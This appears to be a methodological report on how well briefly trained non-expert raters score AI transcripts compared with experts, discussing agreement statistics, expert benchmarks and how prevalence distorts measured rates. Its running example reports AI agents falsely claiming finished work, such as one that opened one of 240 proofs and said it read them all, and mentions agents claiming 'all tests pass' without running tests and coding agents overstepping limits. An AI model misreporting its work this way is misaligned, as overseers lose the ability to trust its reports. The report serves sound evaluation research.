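# How accurately briefly trained non-experts score the behaviour of AI systems

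## What it means to measure AI behaviour with human raters

Human rating is one of the main ways to measure how AI systems behave. A person reads a transcript, the record of what a system said and did in one conversation or task, and scores it using a rubric, the written rules for what score each behaviour gets. Combining the scores gives a figure such as the share of conversations in which a chatbot offered dangerous advice. Developers and government testers use these figures to judge how safe a system is.

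Many raters have no professional knowledge of the field they are judging. They may be crowdworkers, students or trainees, and some start work after only brief training. How useful the final measurement is depends on how closely these raters' scores match the scores experts would have given, and on how large a difference is acceptable for the decision being made.

### Why people score transcripts

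In tests of AI agents (systems that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps), a program often checks whether the agent reached its goal, which gives a pass rate. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, pointed out in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that agents with similar pass rates can still differ in safety, because some are more prone to take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. A pass rate also doesn't show why an agent failed. The institute examined 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks and found that one agent had refused the task in 10% of its attempts, so those failures are not evidence that it lacked skill.

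Searching transcripts for keywords helps only a little. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) looked for refusals by matching the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found that some models refused clearly without using any obvious keyword. They then used a model grader, which is a language model that scores another system's output. Such graders can score thousands of transcripts, but their accuracy has to be checked, and Dubois and colleagues recommend checking it against labels from people who cannot see the grader's output. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), clinicians likewise rated 375 exchanges between simulated users and chatbots without seeing the automated scores.

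The check matters because graders do well on some behaviours and badly on others. In the study by Dubois and colleagues, one grader matched the researcher's own labels on refusals in 99.0% of cases. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gave five language models transcripts of customer-service agents and asked whether the agent had completed its task. A database already held the correct answers. No model scored above 0.65 under any prompt at telling false claims of success from real successes, on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Confident closing messages misled the models. The five included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer graders may do better, but testing this would require trustworthy reference scores.

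### What a score describes

A score can describe a system's capability, its propensity, or the quality of one of its outputs. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) gives the usual informal distinction, in which capability is what a system can do and propensity is what it tends to do. For example, an agent may be able to read 200 files but stop after 80. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that, among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance. Output quality is a property of a single reply or report, such as how empathic it is or how well it solves a business case.

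The choice of concept affects how much evidence is needed and how it is scored. One clean success is strong evidence of a capability, but a propensity is a rate, and estimating it takes many transcripts from conditions close to ordinary use. Quality usually needs a numerical scale rather than a yes or no. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts choosing a concept before choosing a metric.

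### An example with 500 transcripts

An evaluator might have 500 transcripts of an AI agent at work and want to know how often the agent claims to have finished work that it did not finish. This propensity is well documented. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of files. In 35.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review although it had left at least one file unopened. The share ranged from 8% to 55% across models. In one run, the agent opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all.

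Suppose that experts would find a false claim in 100 of the 500 transcripts, a rate of 20%. Before non-expert raters begin, the evaluator decides that their rate must be within 5 percentage points of the experts' rate on the same transcripts. The non-experts must therefore find false claims in between 75 and 125 transcripts. The choice of 5 points, rather than 2 or 10, depends on the decision that the evaluator will use the rate to make.

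### From transcripts to a decision

Measurement begins with choosing transcripts. Dubois and colleagues advise oversampling rare but important cases when the aim is to understand a behaviour or test a grader. A random sample is simpler for estimating a rate, because an evaluator who has picked out suspicious transcripts must reweight the result.

Small decisions in the rubric can change the result substantially. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if a single line unique to it had reached the agent. Of the runs that passed as having covered everything under this lenient rule, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines. A stricter rule would have produced a different rate from the same transcripts. Dubois and colleagues noticed only when they reviewed their results that their original definition of an indirect refusal did not mention abandoning a task and declaring it unsolvable,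 which some agents had done.

Training has to give raters the context that the rubric leaves out. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a co-author who had not worked with the community participants applied rubrics based on their views, and sometimes interpreted the rubrics differently than the designer intended. This rater read one criterion as forbidding all embellishment because they lacked the context that would have ruled out that reading.

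The raters then score the behaviour, which is hard work when the record is a long agent transcript. According to the AI Security Institute, each such transcript contains the equivalent of dozens of pages, and many in its case study were as long as a novel. To catch a false claim of finished work, a rater has to establish that something did not happen, which may mean searching the whole transcript. Smyth and colleagues used a program to list the files the agent had and had not opened, so their model grader only had to compare the list with the agent's report. Human raters could be given the same kind of list.

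To turn raters' scores into a rate, the evaluator must choose what to divide by. Smyth and colleagues counted 409 false claims, which is 35.9% of all runs and 52.8% of the runs in which the agent had left files unopened. Both figures are correct, but a rater error of a given size affects each by a different amount.

To check the raters' figure, the evaluator compares it with an expert benchmark, which consists of expert scores for the same transcripts. Experts also disagree with each other. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) used the median of three experts as its reference and warned against treating expert scores as ground truth. If the evaluator knows how far the raters' figure is from the benchmark, they can compare that difference with the tolerance and decide whether to accept the figure, correct it, or pay for experts.

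No published study appears to test whether people with short training, working unsupervised, can score a safety measure to within a stated tolerance, so the evidence has to come from studies of parts of this process.

### Measures of accuracy and agreement

Suppose one non-expert rater scores all 500 transcripts, with these results:

| | Experts: false claim | Experts: no false claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
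| Rater: false claim | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Rater: no false claim | 20 | 360 | 380 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Suppose experts find a behaviour in 100 of 500 transcripts, and a rater marks 80 of those 100 as having it and 360 of the other 400 as free of it. Sensitivity is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the rater marks correctly, which is 80%. Specificity is the share of transcripts without the behaviour that the rater marks correctly, which is 90%. Percentage agreement is the share of all transcripts on which the rater and the experts give the same score, which is 440 of 500, or 88%.

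Percentage agreement flatters raters when a behaviour is rare. A rater who marked every transcript "no false claim" without reading any would agree with the experts in 80% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the form given in the Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement,

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two raters would reach if each gave out labels at random in their usual proportions. The rater in the table says "false claim" 24% of the time and the experts 20%, so chance agreement is 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.656. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.65. The rater who reads nothing gets a kappa of zero.

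Correcting for chance agreement can change the verdict on a study. In *TraceDance* (2026), a system for building tests from records of agents in use, a panel of model graders agreed with human annotators on 81.0% of pass/fail scores. The annotators had failed so many responses that failing every response would have matched 83.3% of their scores. The panel's kappa with the annotators was 0.40, compared with 0.31 between the two annotators. *TraceDance* counts this in favour of automated grading, but agreement with annotators who agree so weakly with each other is modest evidence that the scores are right.

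Numerical scores need another measure, because a rater who gives 7 where an expert gives 8 is nearly right. One such measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items. Suppose one rater gives four reports quality scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10. The variance between reports is 6.67, the variance between the raters' averages is 2, and there is no other disagreement, so the intraclass correlation is 6.67 / 8.67, or 0.77. This version measures absolute agreement. Another version measures consistency, ignores the constant gap of two points and gives 1, so a coefficient is hard to interpret if the version isn't stated. Some researchers instead report how often two scores fall within a set distance of each other. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), 46.7% of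 pairs of annotators' scores lay within ten percentage points of each other.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Kappa between two raters measures only how consistent they are with each other, whereas kappa between a rater and the experts is evidence of accuracy. The Stanford AIMS Lab compares consistency without accuracy to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Suppose the agent often ends with "all tests pass" without having run the tests. If two raters from the same training session both believe it, they will agree on every one of those transcripts and be wrong each time.

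Checking one grader repeatedly has the same limit. Smyth and colleagues had their model grader judge each of 774 incomplete reviews eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, so random variation was small. But a grader can misjudge a certain kind of sentence the same way all eight times, and only a comparison with independent scores would reveal the error.

### Single scores and the total

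The rater in the table missed 20 false claims and raised 40 false alarms, making 60 mistakes in total. The two kinds of mistake partly cancel, so the rater counted 120 false claims instead of 100. The measured rate is 24%, compared with the experts' 20%, and the difference is within the tolerance.

A more cautious rater might miss 30 false claims but raise no false alarms. This rater makes half as many mistakes, agrees with the experts on 94% of transcripts and has a kappa of 0.79. Yet the resulting measured rate is less accurate. It is 14%, which is six points too low and fails the test.

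Biases can also cancel between raters. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six legally trained raters judged whether technical documents complied with the European Union's AI Act. Two had opposing biases, of −0.917 and +0.600. Excluding them raised Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for more than two raters, from 0.651 to 0.786. Their scores lowered agreement on single documents, but their biases would partly offset each other in an average over all six raters. That offset would not help an evaluator who needs to know which documents fail.

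### Too few transcripts and wrong scores

Even if every score is correct, some uncertainty remains because 500 transcripts are only a sample of what the agent does. If the agent makes false claims in 20% of all its work, about 95% of random samples of 500 transcripts will show a rate within 3.5 percentage points of 20%. With 2,000 transcripts, the margin falls to about 1.8 points. Adding transcripts reduces this sampling error, but it doesn't correct for raters who overlook one false claim in five, because they will miss the same share in the larger sample.

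The tolerance of 5 points covers only rater error, because experts and non-experts score the same 500 transcripts and any oddity of the sample affects both. Sampling error also matters if the evaluator wants to generalise to the agent's other work, and it can easily be the larger of the two. Smyth and colleagues recorded explicit false claims in 36 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 5, and a 95% interval for that rate, by the method they use, runs from about 27% to 46%. Resampling the grader's verdicts changed their pooled rates by less than one point. Neither figure accounts for mistakes that the grader makes consistently.

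The simple margins of error also assume that the transcripts are independent. Runs of the same task tend to resemble each other, and in the study by Smyth and colleagues the rates varied strongly among the five review tasks. More runs of those five tasks would estimate their rates more precisely but leave the rate on a sixth kind of task unknown.

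## How the expert benchmark is made and how far experts agree

Experts make mistakes too, although the worked example treated their scores as correct. The amount of error in a benchmark depends partly on how the evaluator builds it.

### Building the benchmark

The evaluator first chooses the experts, and this choice affects how much they will agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, recruited three psychiatrists who differed in subspecialty, theoretical orientation and the patients they treat. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, used six clinicians who all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test they were checking. People with the same employer probably share some habits of judgement. That may make their scores more consistent, but the scores then represent a narrower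 range of professional opinion.

The experts then score the same transcripts independently. If they discuss the transcripts first, nobody can tell afterwards how much they initially disagreed. The evaluator usually needs a single score per transcript, and every way of getting one discards some information.

A median ignores how far an outlying score is from the others. Scores of 1, 4 and 4 have the same median as three scores of 4, although the expert who gave the 1 may have spotted a danger that the others missed. If one of three experts is always the strictest and another always the most lenient, the median is the remaining expert's score. An average takes every expert's score into account, but it can produce a score that none of them would defend.

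A benchmark made by majority vote doesn't show which labels were unanimous and which were split. Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of 90 conversations on five dimensions, which makes 450 labels. The clinicians were unanimous on 336 labels, split two to one on 113, and all disagreed on the last one. Each trio consisted of a psychologist and two counsellors or therapists, and the psychologist was the dissenter in only 7 of the 113 splits. Using the psychologists' ratings alone would have changed just those 7 labels, so the choice between a majority vote and a single senior expert made little difference in this study.

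Sometimes there is no majority among the experts. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots treat teenagers, three clinicians each sorted the cases into four categories. At least two agreed on 612 of the 658 cases, and the researchers compared their model graders with the clinicians only on those. The other 46 are probably among the hardest, so leaving them out will tend to make a rater look more accurate.

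Experts can also discuss their scores until they agree. Discussion corrects plain oversights, such as a sentence one expert missed in a long transcript. But the agreed score doesn't show whether an expert who disagreed changed their mind or just gave in. An evaluator who keeps the original scores can still report how much the experts disagreed before the discussion.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

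Jafari and colleagues tested whether trained experts with a shared rubric produce a stable benchmark. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders, and collected 360 responses from four language models. Three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute norming session, in which they reviewed the scales, scored practice examples and discussed their differences. Each then scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each one.

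| Factor | Intraclass correlation, one rater | Intraclass correlation, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
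| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

Jafari and colleagues follow the convention that an intraclass correlation below 0.40 is poor, and no factor reached 0.40 for a single rater. The pooled correlation was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variance in the scores came from real differences between the responses.

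Averaging several raters makes a benchmark more stable. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.269 and three raters, this gives the 0.525 in the table. Reaching 0.75, which the same convention calls excellent, would take nine psychiatrists for the pooled scores and 32 for boundaries, if the added psychiatrists disagreed as much as these three did. Jafari and colleagues argue that a larger panel cannot resolve the disagreement. It would give an average that another large panel could reproduce, but that average would still summarise conflicting opinions and might not match any psychiatrist's view.

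The raters disagreed most on boundaries, meaning how clearly a response stated the limits of an AI system. Rater A's scores averaged 3.82 and Rater C's 2.13, because Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. Jafari and colleagues took the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but a constant difference in standards can produce a negative alpha by itself. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, they would differ on every response, whereas two scores drawn at random from all the scores would differ only half the time. Alpha would be about −1, although neither rater had ranked any response above another. The intraclass correlation for boundaries is slightly positive, which also suggests a gap in standards more than opposite rankings.

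In interviews afterwards, Rater C explained the low scores. Rater C gave a high grade only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, because the chatbot could not know how isolated the user was or whom they might consult. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The psychiatrists' general priorities also differed. Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone and tended to pass those that could not. Rater B worried that a safe but cold response would make the user close the chat and never try again, and Rater C stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong for another.

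These explanations fit the boundary scores well, because Rater C's stated rule predicts the long run of 2s. They are weaker evidence about the other factors. The psychiatrists gave their reasons after scoring, and each scored every response only once, so nobody knows how often they would have given the same response a different score a second time. Jafari and colleagues also interpret Rater C's scores inconsistently. They describe 5 as the best score on every factor, but take Rater C's high scores on the two harm factors to mean more harm. If 5 was the best score there too, Rater C thought the responses less harmful than the other raters did, and was not as uniformly strict as Jafari and colleagues suggest.

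The raters also disagreed somewhat more on dangerous subjects. The mean absolute deviation between them was 0.598 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The difference of 0.137 points has a 95% interval from 0.024 to 0.256, so it is probably real, but it is small compared with the disagreement on every subject.

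### A more concrete rubric

Bentley and colleagues found much better agreement when validating VERA-MH, an automated test in which a language model plays a user, who may or may not be at risk of suicide, and talks to a chatbot. A rubric sorts the chatbot's behaviour on each dimension into best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. Krippendorff's alpha between the clinicians was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82), compared with a pooled 0.147 for the psychiatrists.

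The subject can't explain the gap, since suicide was among the topics on which the psychiatrists disagreed most. The two groups also had different scoring tasks. The psychiatrists rated qualities such as empathy on a five-point scale. The VERA-MH clinicians filled in a form with 30 items, each with its own definition and tied to a particular behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked clearly about suicidal thoughts when needed. They read whole conversations of up to 20 turns, while the psychiatrists saw one reply to one message. The VERA-MH rubric also covered the question that had divided the psychiatrists. It classed a chatbot's failure to remind the user that it is an AI as suboptimal, with low potential for harm.

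The clinicians also trained together and received general feedback after every 30 conversations. Alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations and 0.77 at the end, so the feedback didn't visibly raise agreement, though it may have limited the decline. Because all these features changed together, as did the employer and the mix of professions, it is impossible to tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to the rubric.

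Even with this form, 229 of the 1,350 pairs of clinician ratings (17%) differed. In the most common mismatch, which was also one of the most serious, one clinician chose best practice and the other chose high potential for harm. This is probably because the most severe item a clinician ticks sets the rating for the whole dimension. Two clinicians who disagree about a single item, such as whether the chatbot gave a proper crisis contact, can give ratings at opposite ends of the scale.

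Clinicians again agreed less on a broader judgement in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an audit of nine chatbots. In the audit, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of how concerning individual turns in a conversation were. The correlation between two clinicians who rated the same item was 0.41, and the intraclass correlation was 0.31, not far above the psychiatrists' figure. Agreement was much higher between the model grader and a psychiatrist on the research team, with an intraclass correlation of 0.73 for scores of whole conversations. The psychiatrist had helped design the audit, so he knew better than the other clinicians what the scores were meant to capture.

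SAFE-Teen is the best evidence that detailed rules don't guarantee agreement. Clinicians helped refine its 22 safety criteria over 11 rounds of review. Ten of them then rated 30 simulated conversations, three clinicians to each, in two rounds with norming sessions. Their agreement was still only 0.55 (alpha), and most disagreements were about whether a criterion applied to the conversation at all, rather than how well the chatbot had met it.

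Mock and colleagues report that clinicians found it hard to tell a partly met criterion from a missed one. Clinicians also disagreed about how actively a chatbot should probe for risk, since its questions can introduce worries the teenager didn't have. Fewer categories or sharper definitions might reduce the first problem, but the disagreement about probing is over what good care requires. Mock and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to differences in values and training, but they base this partly on the psychiatrist study, so it does not independently support that study's explanation.

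### Experts made by practice

In some studies the experts are people who have learned one rubric very well. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, compared two groups of research assistants on six tasks with business texts, such as sorting customer-service messages by intent. The experts were three undergraduates who had helped write the guidelines. The paper's "crowd workers" were three other assistants who received the finished guidelines but had not helped write them. Each group labelled 200 to 300 texts per task.

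The group that had helped to write the guidelines agreed more on every task, by 0.1 to 0.4 points of kappa. On customer intent, its mean kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.23 for the other group. Neither group had professional knowledge that the other lacked, so the difference probably comes from practice and discussion. Written rules alone did not give the second group the understanding that the first group shared, and briefly trained raters are in much the same position as the second group. Some of the first group's higher agreement could also come from conventions that its members settled on together and never wrote down.

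Cheng and colleagues developed the guidelines in cycles. The assistants labelled a sample independently, measured their agreement, discussed the cases they disagreed on and labelled the same sample again in a new order. Once they agreed well enough, they moved to new texts. They stopped only when they reached the agreement threshold on their first pass through a new sample. Requiring agreement on a first pass guards against mistaking memory of discussed cases for a shared understanding of the rules.

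The researchers then gave GPT-4o either these refined guidelines or a version written in one go. The model's kappa with the expert labels was 0.1 to 0.5 higher with the refined version. But the experts had used the refined guidelines to make those labels, so the comparison favoured that version. It shows that a rater matches a benchmark better when working from the rules that produced it, but not whether the refined rules describe customer intent more accurately. The practical lesson for evaluators is to give non-experts the same version of the rubric that the experts used, including any decisions the experts made as they worked.

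The choice of benchmark can also change which raters appear accurate. On customer intent, most language models agreed better with the crowd labels than with the expert ones. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the models and the crowd workers were making the same mistakes. When they mixed crowd labels into the expert benchmark, the models' measured agreement changed on this task but barely changed on sorting business proposals.

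### What a disagreement with an expert measures

If a non-expert and an expert give different scores, either of them may be wrong. Cheng and colleagues derive how the two error rates combine. They were studying language models, but the derivation applies equally to human raters. Let T be the share of transcripts that the non-expert scores correctly, e the expert's error rate and R the share on which the two agree. With two possible labels, and an expert who errs equally often in either direction,

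R = (1 − 2e)T + e + J,

where J is the extra agreement that arises if the two tend to give the same label, whether right or wrong. J is zero if their mistakes are unrelated.

Suppose the expert and the non-expert each score 10% of transcripts wrongly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of transcripts and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. An evaluator who treated the expert's scores as correct would conclude that the non-expert was wrong on 18% of transcripts, nearly double the real figure. Even a perfect non-expert would agree with this expert only 90% of the time. Shared mistakes, such as both believing an unfounded claim that "all tests pass", have the opposite effect and make the non-expert look more accurate.

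Shared mistakes are hard to detect from the scores alone. Cheng and colleagues looked for them using only the texts on which all three experts agreed, and treated those labels as nearly certain. For the best model on each task, J was at most 0.01 in four of the six tasks. Unanimous cases are probably the easy ones, so this check may miss shared mistakes on the hard ones.

A similar ceiling applies to correlations. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that two clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.41, while a clinician and the model grader correlated at 0.49. If every clinician tracks the same underlying quality equally well and their errors are unrelated, each clinician's correlation with that quality is the square root of 0.41, or 0.64. Even a grader that measured the quality perfectly would then correlate with a single clinician at only 0.64. On the same assumptions, 0.49 implies a correlation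 of 0.49 / 0.64, about 0.77, between the grader and the underlying quality. Without the figure for two clinicians, 0.49 would make the grader look poor. The calculation fails if the clinicians are not tracking a single quality, and the psychiatrists' interviews suggest this can happen.

Any figure for non-expert accuracy therefore needs expert-to-expert agreement beside it, measured on the same transcripts with the same statistic. The two figures must also compare raters in the same way. In the VERA-MH study, with GPT-4o as the grader, alpha was 0.81 between the grader and the clinicians' majority, and 0.77 among the clinicians. A majority of three contains less random error than one person's ratings, so the higher alpha doesn't show that the grader is better than a clinician. When Bentley and colleagues added the grader to the pool as one more rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without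 it.

Disagreement between experts also limits which tolerances an evaluator can test. In the example with 500 transcripts, suppose one expert finds 85 false claims (17%) and another finds 125 (25%). A non-expert who finds 115 (23%) is six points from the first expert and two from the second, so with a tolerance of five points, the non-expert passes or fails depending on which expert the evaluator hired. The experts are eight points apart, so they would fail the same test if compared with each other. More experts or a clearer rubric might narrow the gap, but until then, a score within five points of one expert's is weak evidence that the non-expert is accurate.

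### Behaviours without an agreed answer

All of this assumes that a correct score exists and that experts sometimes miss it, which Jafari and colleagues doubt for mental health. As Rater B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Whether a reply helps depends on who reads it and what happens over the following months, neither of which a rater can see. On this view, a non-expert's scores for empathy or boundaries can't be called accurate or inaccurate, because they can only be compared with one expert's opinion. Further norming wouldn't help either. The psychiatrists had already had 90 minutes of it, and Jafari and colleagues fear that longer sessions would replace independent judgement with conformity.

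The usual reply is that an evaluator can give a question a correct answer by setting the rule for scoring it. Cheng and colleagues distinguish descriptive scoring, which aims to capture the range of raters' views, from prescriptive scoring, which asks every rater to apply a single definition. A prescriptive rubric can replace "Are the boundaries adequate?" with "Did the chatbot remind the user that it is an AI?" Rater A and Rater C could both answer the second question correctly while still disagreeing about whether the reminder matters, and a non-expert's answer to it would also be right or wrong.

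This reply works for measurement, but it doesn't settle the original dispute. Someone still has to decide whether the reminder belongs in the rubric, and high agreement afterwards is not evidence that the reminder protects anyone. An evaluator should report a rate measured this way as the rate at which chatbots break a particular rule. Some concerns also can't be turned into checkable rules. The SAFE-Teen clinicians had detailed criteria and still had to judge when a criterion applied.

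The objection is therefore strong for some behaviours and weak for others, even within one transcript. Whether an AI agent opened a file is a matter of fact that can be checked in the record of its actions. Whether "I've gone through the proofs" counts as a claim to have read all of them is a matter of convention that can be settled in the rubric before scoring begins. Whether the claim was serious enough to worry about may remain a matter of opinion. For such judgements, Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring expert agreement on each factor before combining any scores. Where agreement is low, they would keep each expert's ratings separate and record the clinical approach behind them. A non-expert can then be compared with each approach, but no single accuracy figure will describe the result.

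## How scoring mistakes become error in the result

If experts agree well enough for their scores to be treated as correct, an evaluator can calculate how much a non-expert's mistakes change the measured rate of a behaviour. This error depends on how common the behaviour is as well as on the rater, so a rater whose scores give an accurate rate for one AI system can produce a badly wrong rate for another.

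### From mistakes to a measured rate

A measured rate mixes correct finds with false alarms. If t is the true rate, correct finds make up sensitivity × t of all transcripts, and false alarms make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − t). The measured rate p is the sum:

p = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t).

The rater in the worked example has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Suppose this rater reads 1,000 transcripts from an agent, and 50 of them (5%) contain a false claim. The rater finds 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. The measured rate is 13.5%, which is 2.7 times the true rate, even though the rater scored 89.5% of the transcripts correctly. If half the transcripts contained a false claim, the same rater would find 400 of the 500 and wrongly flag 50 of the other 500, for a measured rate of 45%.

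| True rate | Measured rate | Error in points | Transcripts scored correctly | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.7% | +9.7 | 89.9% | 0.12 |
| 5% | 13.5% | +8.5 | 89.5% | 0.39 |
| 20% | 24.0% | +4.0 | 88.0% | 0.65 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 86.7% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 45.0% | −5.0 | 85.0% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 66.0% | −14.0 | 82.0% | 0.55 |

Misses and false alarms cancel when there are equally many of each, which happens at a true rate of

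(1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)).

For this rater, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true rate is 0.1 / 0.3, or one third. The measured rate is too high below that point and too low above it. With a tolerance of 5 points, the rater passes only if the true rate is between about 17% and 50%. The agent in the worked example made false claims in 20% of transcripts, so the rater passed partly by luck. If an evaluator then used the same rater on a safer agent with a true rate of 5%, the result would be wrong by 8.5 points, and the evaluator would have no warning.

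A grader's mistakes can cancel out at almost any level of true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model grader that accepts 90% of correct answers but also 30% of incorrect ones. Its mistakes cancel when 75% of the answers are correct. It overstates the accuracy of systems below that level and understates the accuracy of those above it. The formula gives an apparent accuracy of 54% for a system that is right 40% of the time, and 84% for one that is right 90% of the time.

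A rater's sensitivity and specificity will often change from one set of transcripts to another, but all these figures are based on constant values. A rater who catches every blatant false claim in a practice set may miss half of the subtle ones in real work. The formula still holds for any one set of transcripts, but only with the rater's error rates on that set.

### When the behaviour is rare

Misses can lower the measured rate of a behaviour by no more than its true rate. When the behaviour is rare, false alarms can raise the measured rate by much more than that, because scorers can wrongly flag any of the many transcripts that don't contain it.

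*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) calculates how labelling mistakes affect an estimate at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. A language model labels a daily sample of posts, and the company uses the labels to estimate what share of views go to posts that break a policy. Suppose the true share is 0.1%. A labeller with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of only 0.1% would produce an estimate of about 0.19%, and just over half of the posts it flagged would break no rule. If its sensitivity fell to 50%, the estimate would be closer to the truth, at about 0.15%, even though the labeller would miss half of the violations.

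These examples are calculated because Pinterest keeps its real rates confidential, but the company's procedures follow from them. Its staff tune the labelling prompts to keep false positives low while limiting how many violations the model misses. They also treat a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until experts have checked the posts that contributed most to it. Dobi and colleagues report that the false positives are mostly material close to the policy line. Non-expert raters may well make mistakes on similarly borderline cases, such as an agent's vague remark that it has "gone through" some files.

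The same arithmetic applies to human raters. Suppose a rater has a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 80%, and the behaviour occurs in 1% of transcripts. The rater will report a rate of about 1.8%, and more than half of the flagged transcripts will be false alarms. This error of 0.8 points is well within a tolerance of 5 points, but so is the 1-point error of someone who reports 0% without reading any transcripts. For a rare behaviour, the evaluator needs a much smaller tolerance, or one stated as a fraction of the true rate. The right size depends on the safety decision that the result will inform.

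Establishing that a rater's false-positive rate is low enough also takes many transcripts. If a rater raises no false alarms on 300 clean transcripts, the 95% upper limit for the false-positive rate is still about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean transcripts with no false alarms. Dobi and colleagues therefore size their validation samples by the number of clean items.

### Why a kappa cut-off doesn't establish a tolerance

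Researchers often accept raters whose kappa with the experts exceeds a conventional threshold. But kappa also changes with the true rate. The rater in the table has a kappa of 0.70 when half the transcripts contain a false claim and 0.39 when 5% do, even though the rater's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases. Kappa falls because chance agreement rises from 50% to about 83% as false claims become rare, which leaves less room for the rater to do better than chance.

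Kappa doesn't track the error in the measured rate either. It is 0.70 both at a true rate of one third, where the measured rate is exactly right, and at a true rate of one half, where the measured rate is 5 points too low. The cautious rater described earlier had a kappa of 0.79 but failed the 5-point test.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) show in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* that kappa can change greatly while the rate of agreement stays the same. Two veterinary ophthalmologists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but in nearly all of these cases both said "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. The researchers then altered the data so that the 53 agreements were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no". Agreement was still 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.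 Kowalska and colleagues call the usual cut-offs for "good" or "fair" kappa somewhat arbitrary.

In evaluations of AI systems, kappa can be close to zero when nearly all items fall into one category. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts judged items that were nearly all correct. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.067. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, compared a model grader with human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for file-reading violations, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two kinds of violation that agents seldom committed.

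Both papers attribute the low values to the imbalance between the categories. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the raters did well. Suppose humans flag one run in 100 and a grader flags a different one. They agree on 98% of runs and kappa is −0.01, yet the grader has missed the only violation the humans found. Similarly, of the eight dogs' eyes for which at least one examiner said "no", both said it for only one. A low kappa on a rare behaviour can mean that the raters can't recognise it, or that the sample contained too few cases to tell whether they can.

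*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* also reports a prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which is twice the percentage agreement minus 1. This kappa depends only on percentage agreement, so it shares its weakness. At a true rate of 5%, someone who marks every transcript as clean scores 0.90, while the rater in the table, who finds four in five false claims, scores 0.79.

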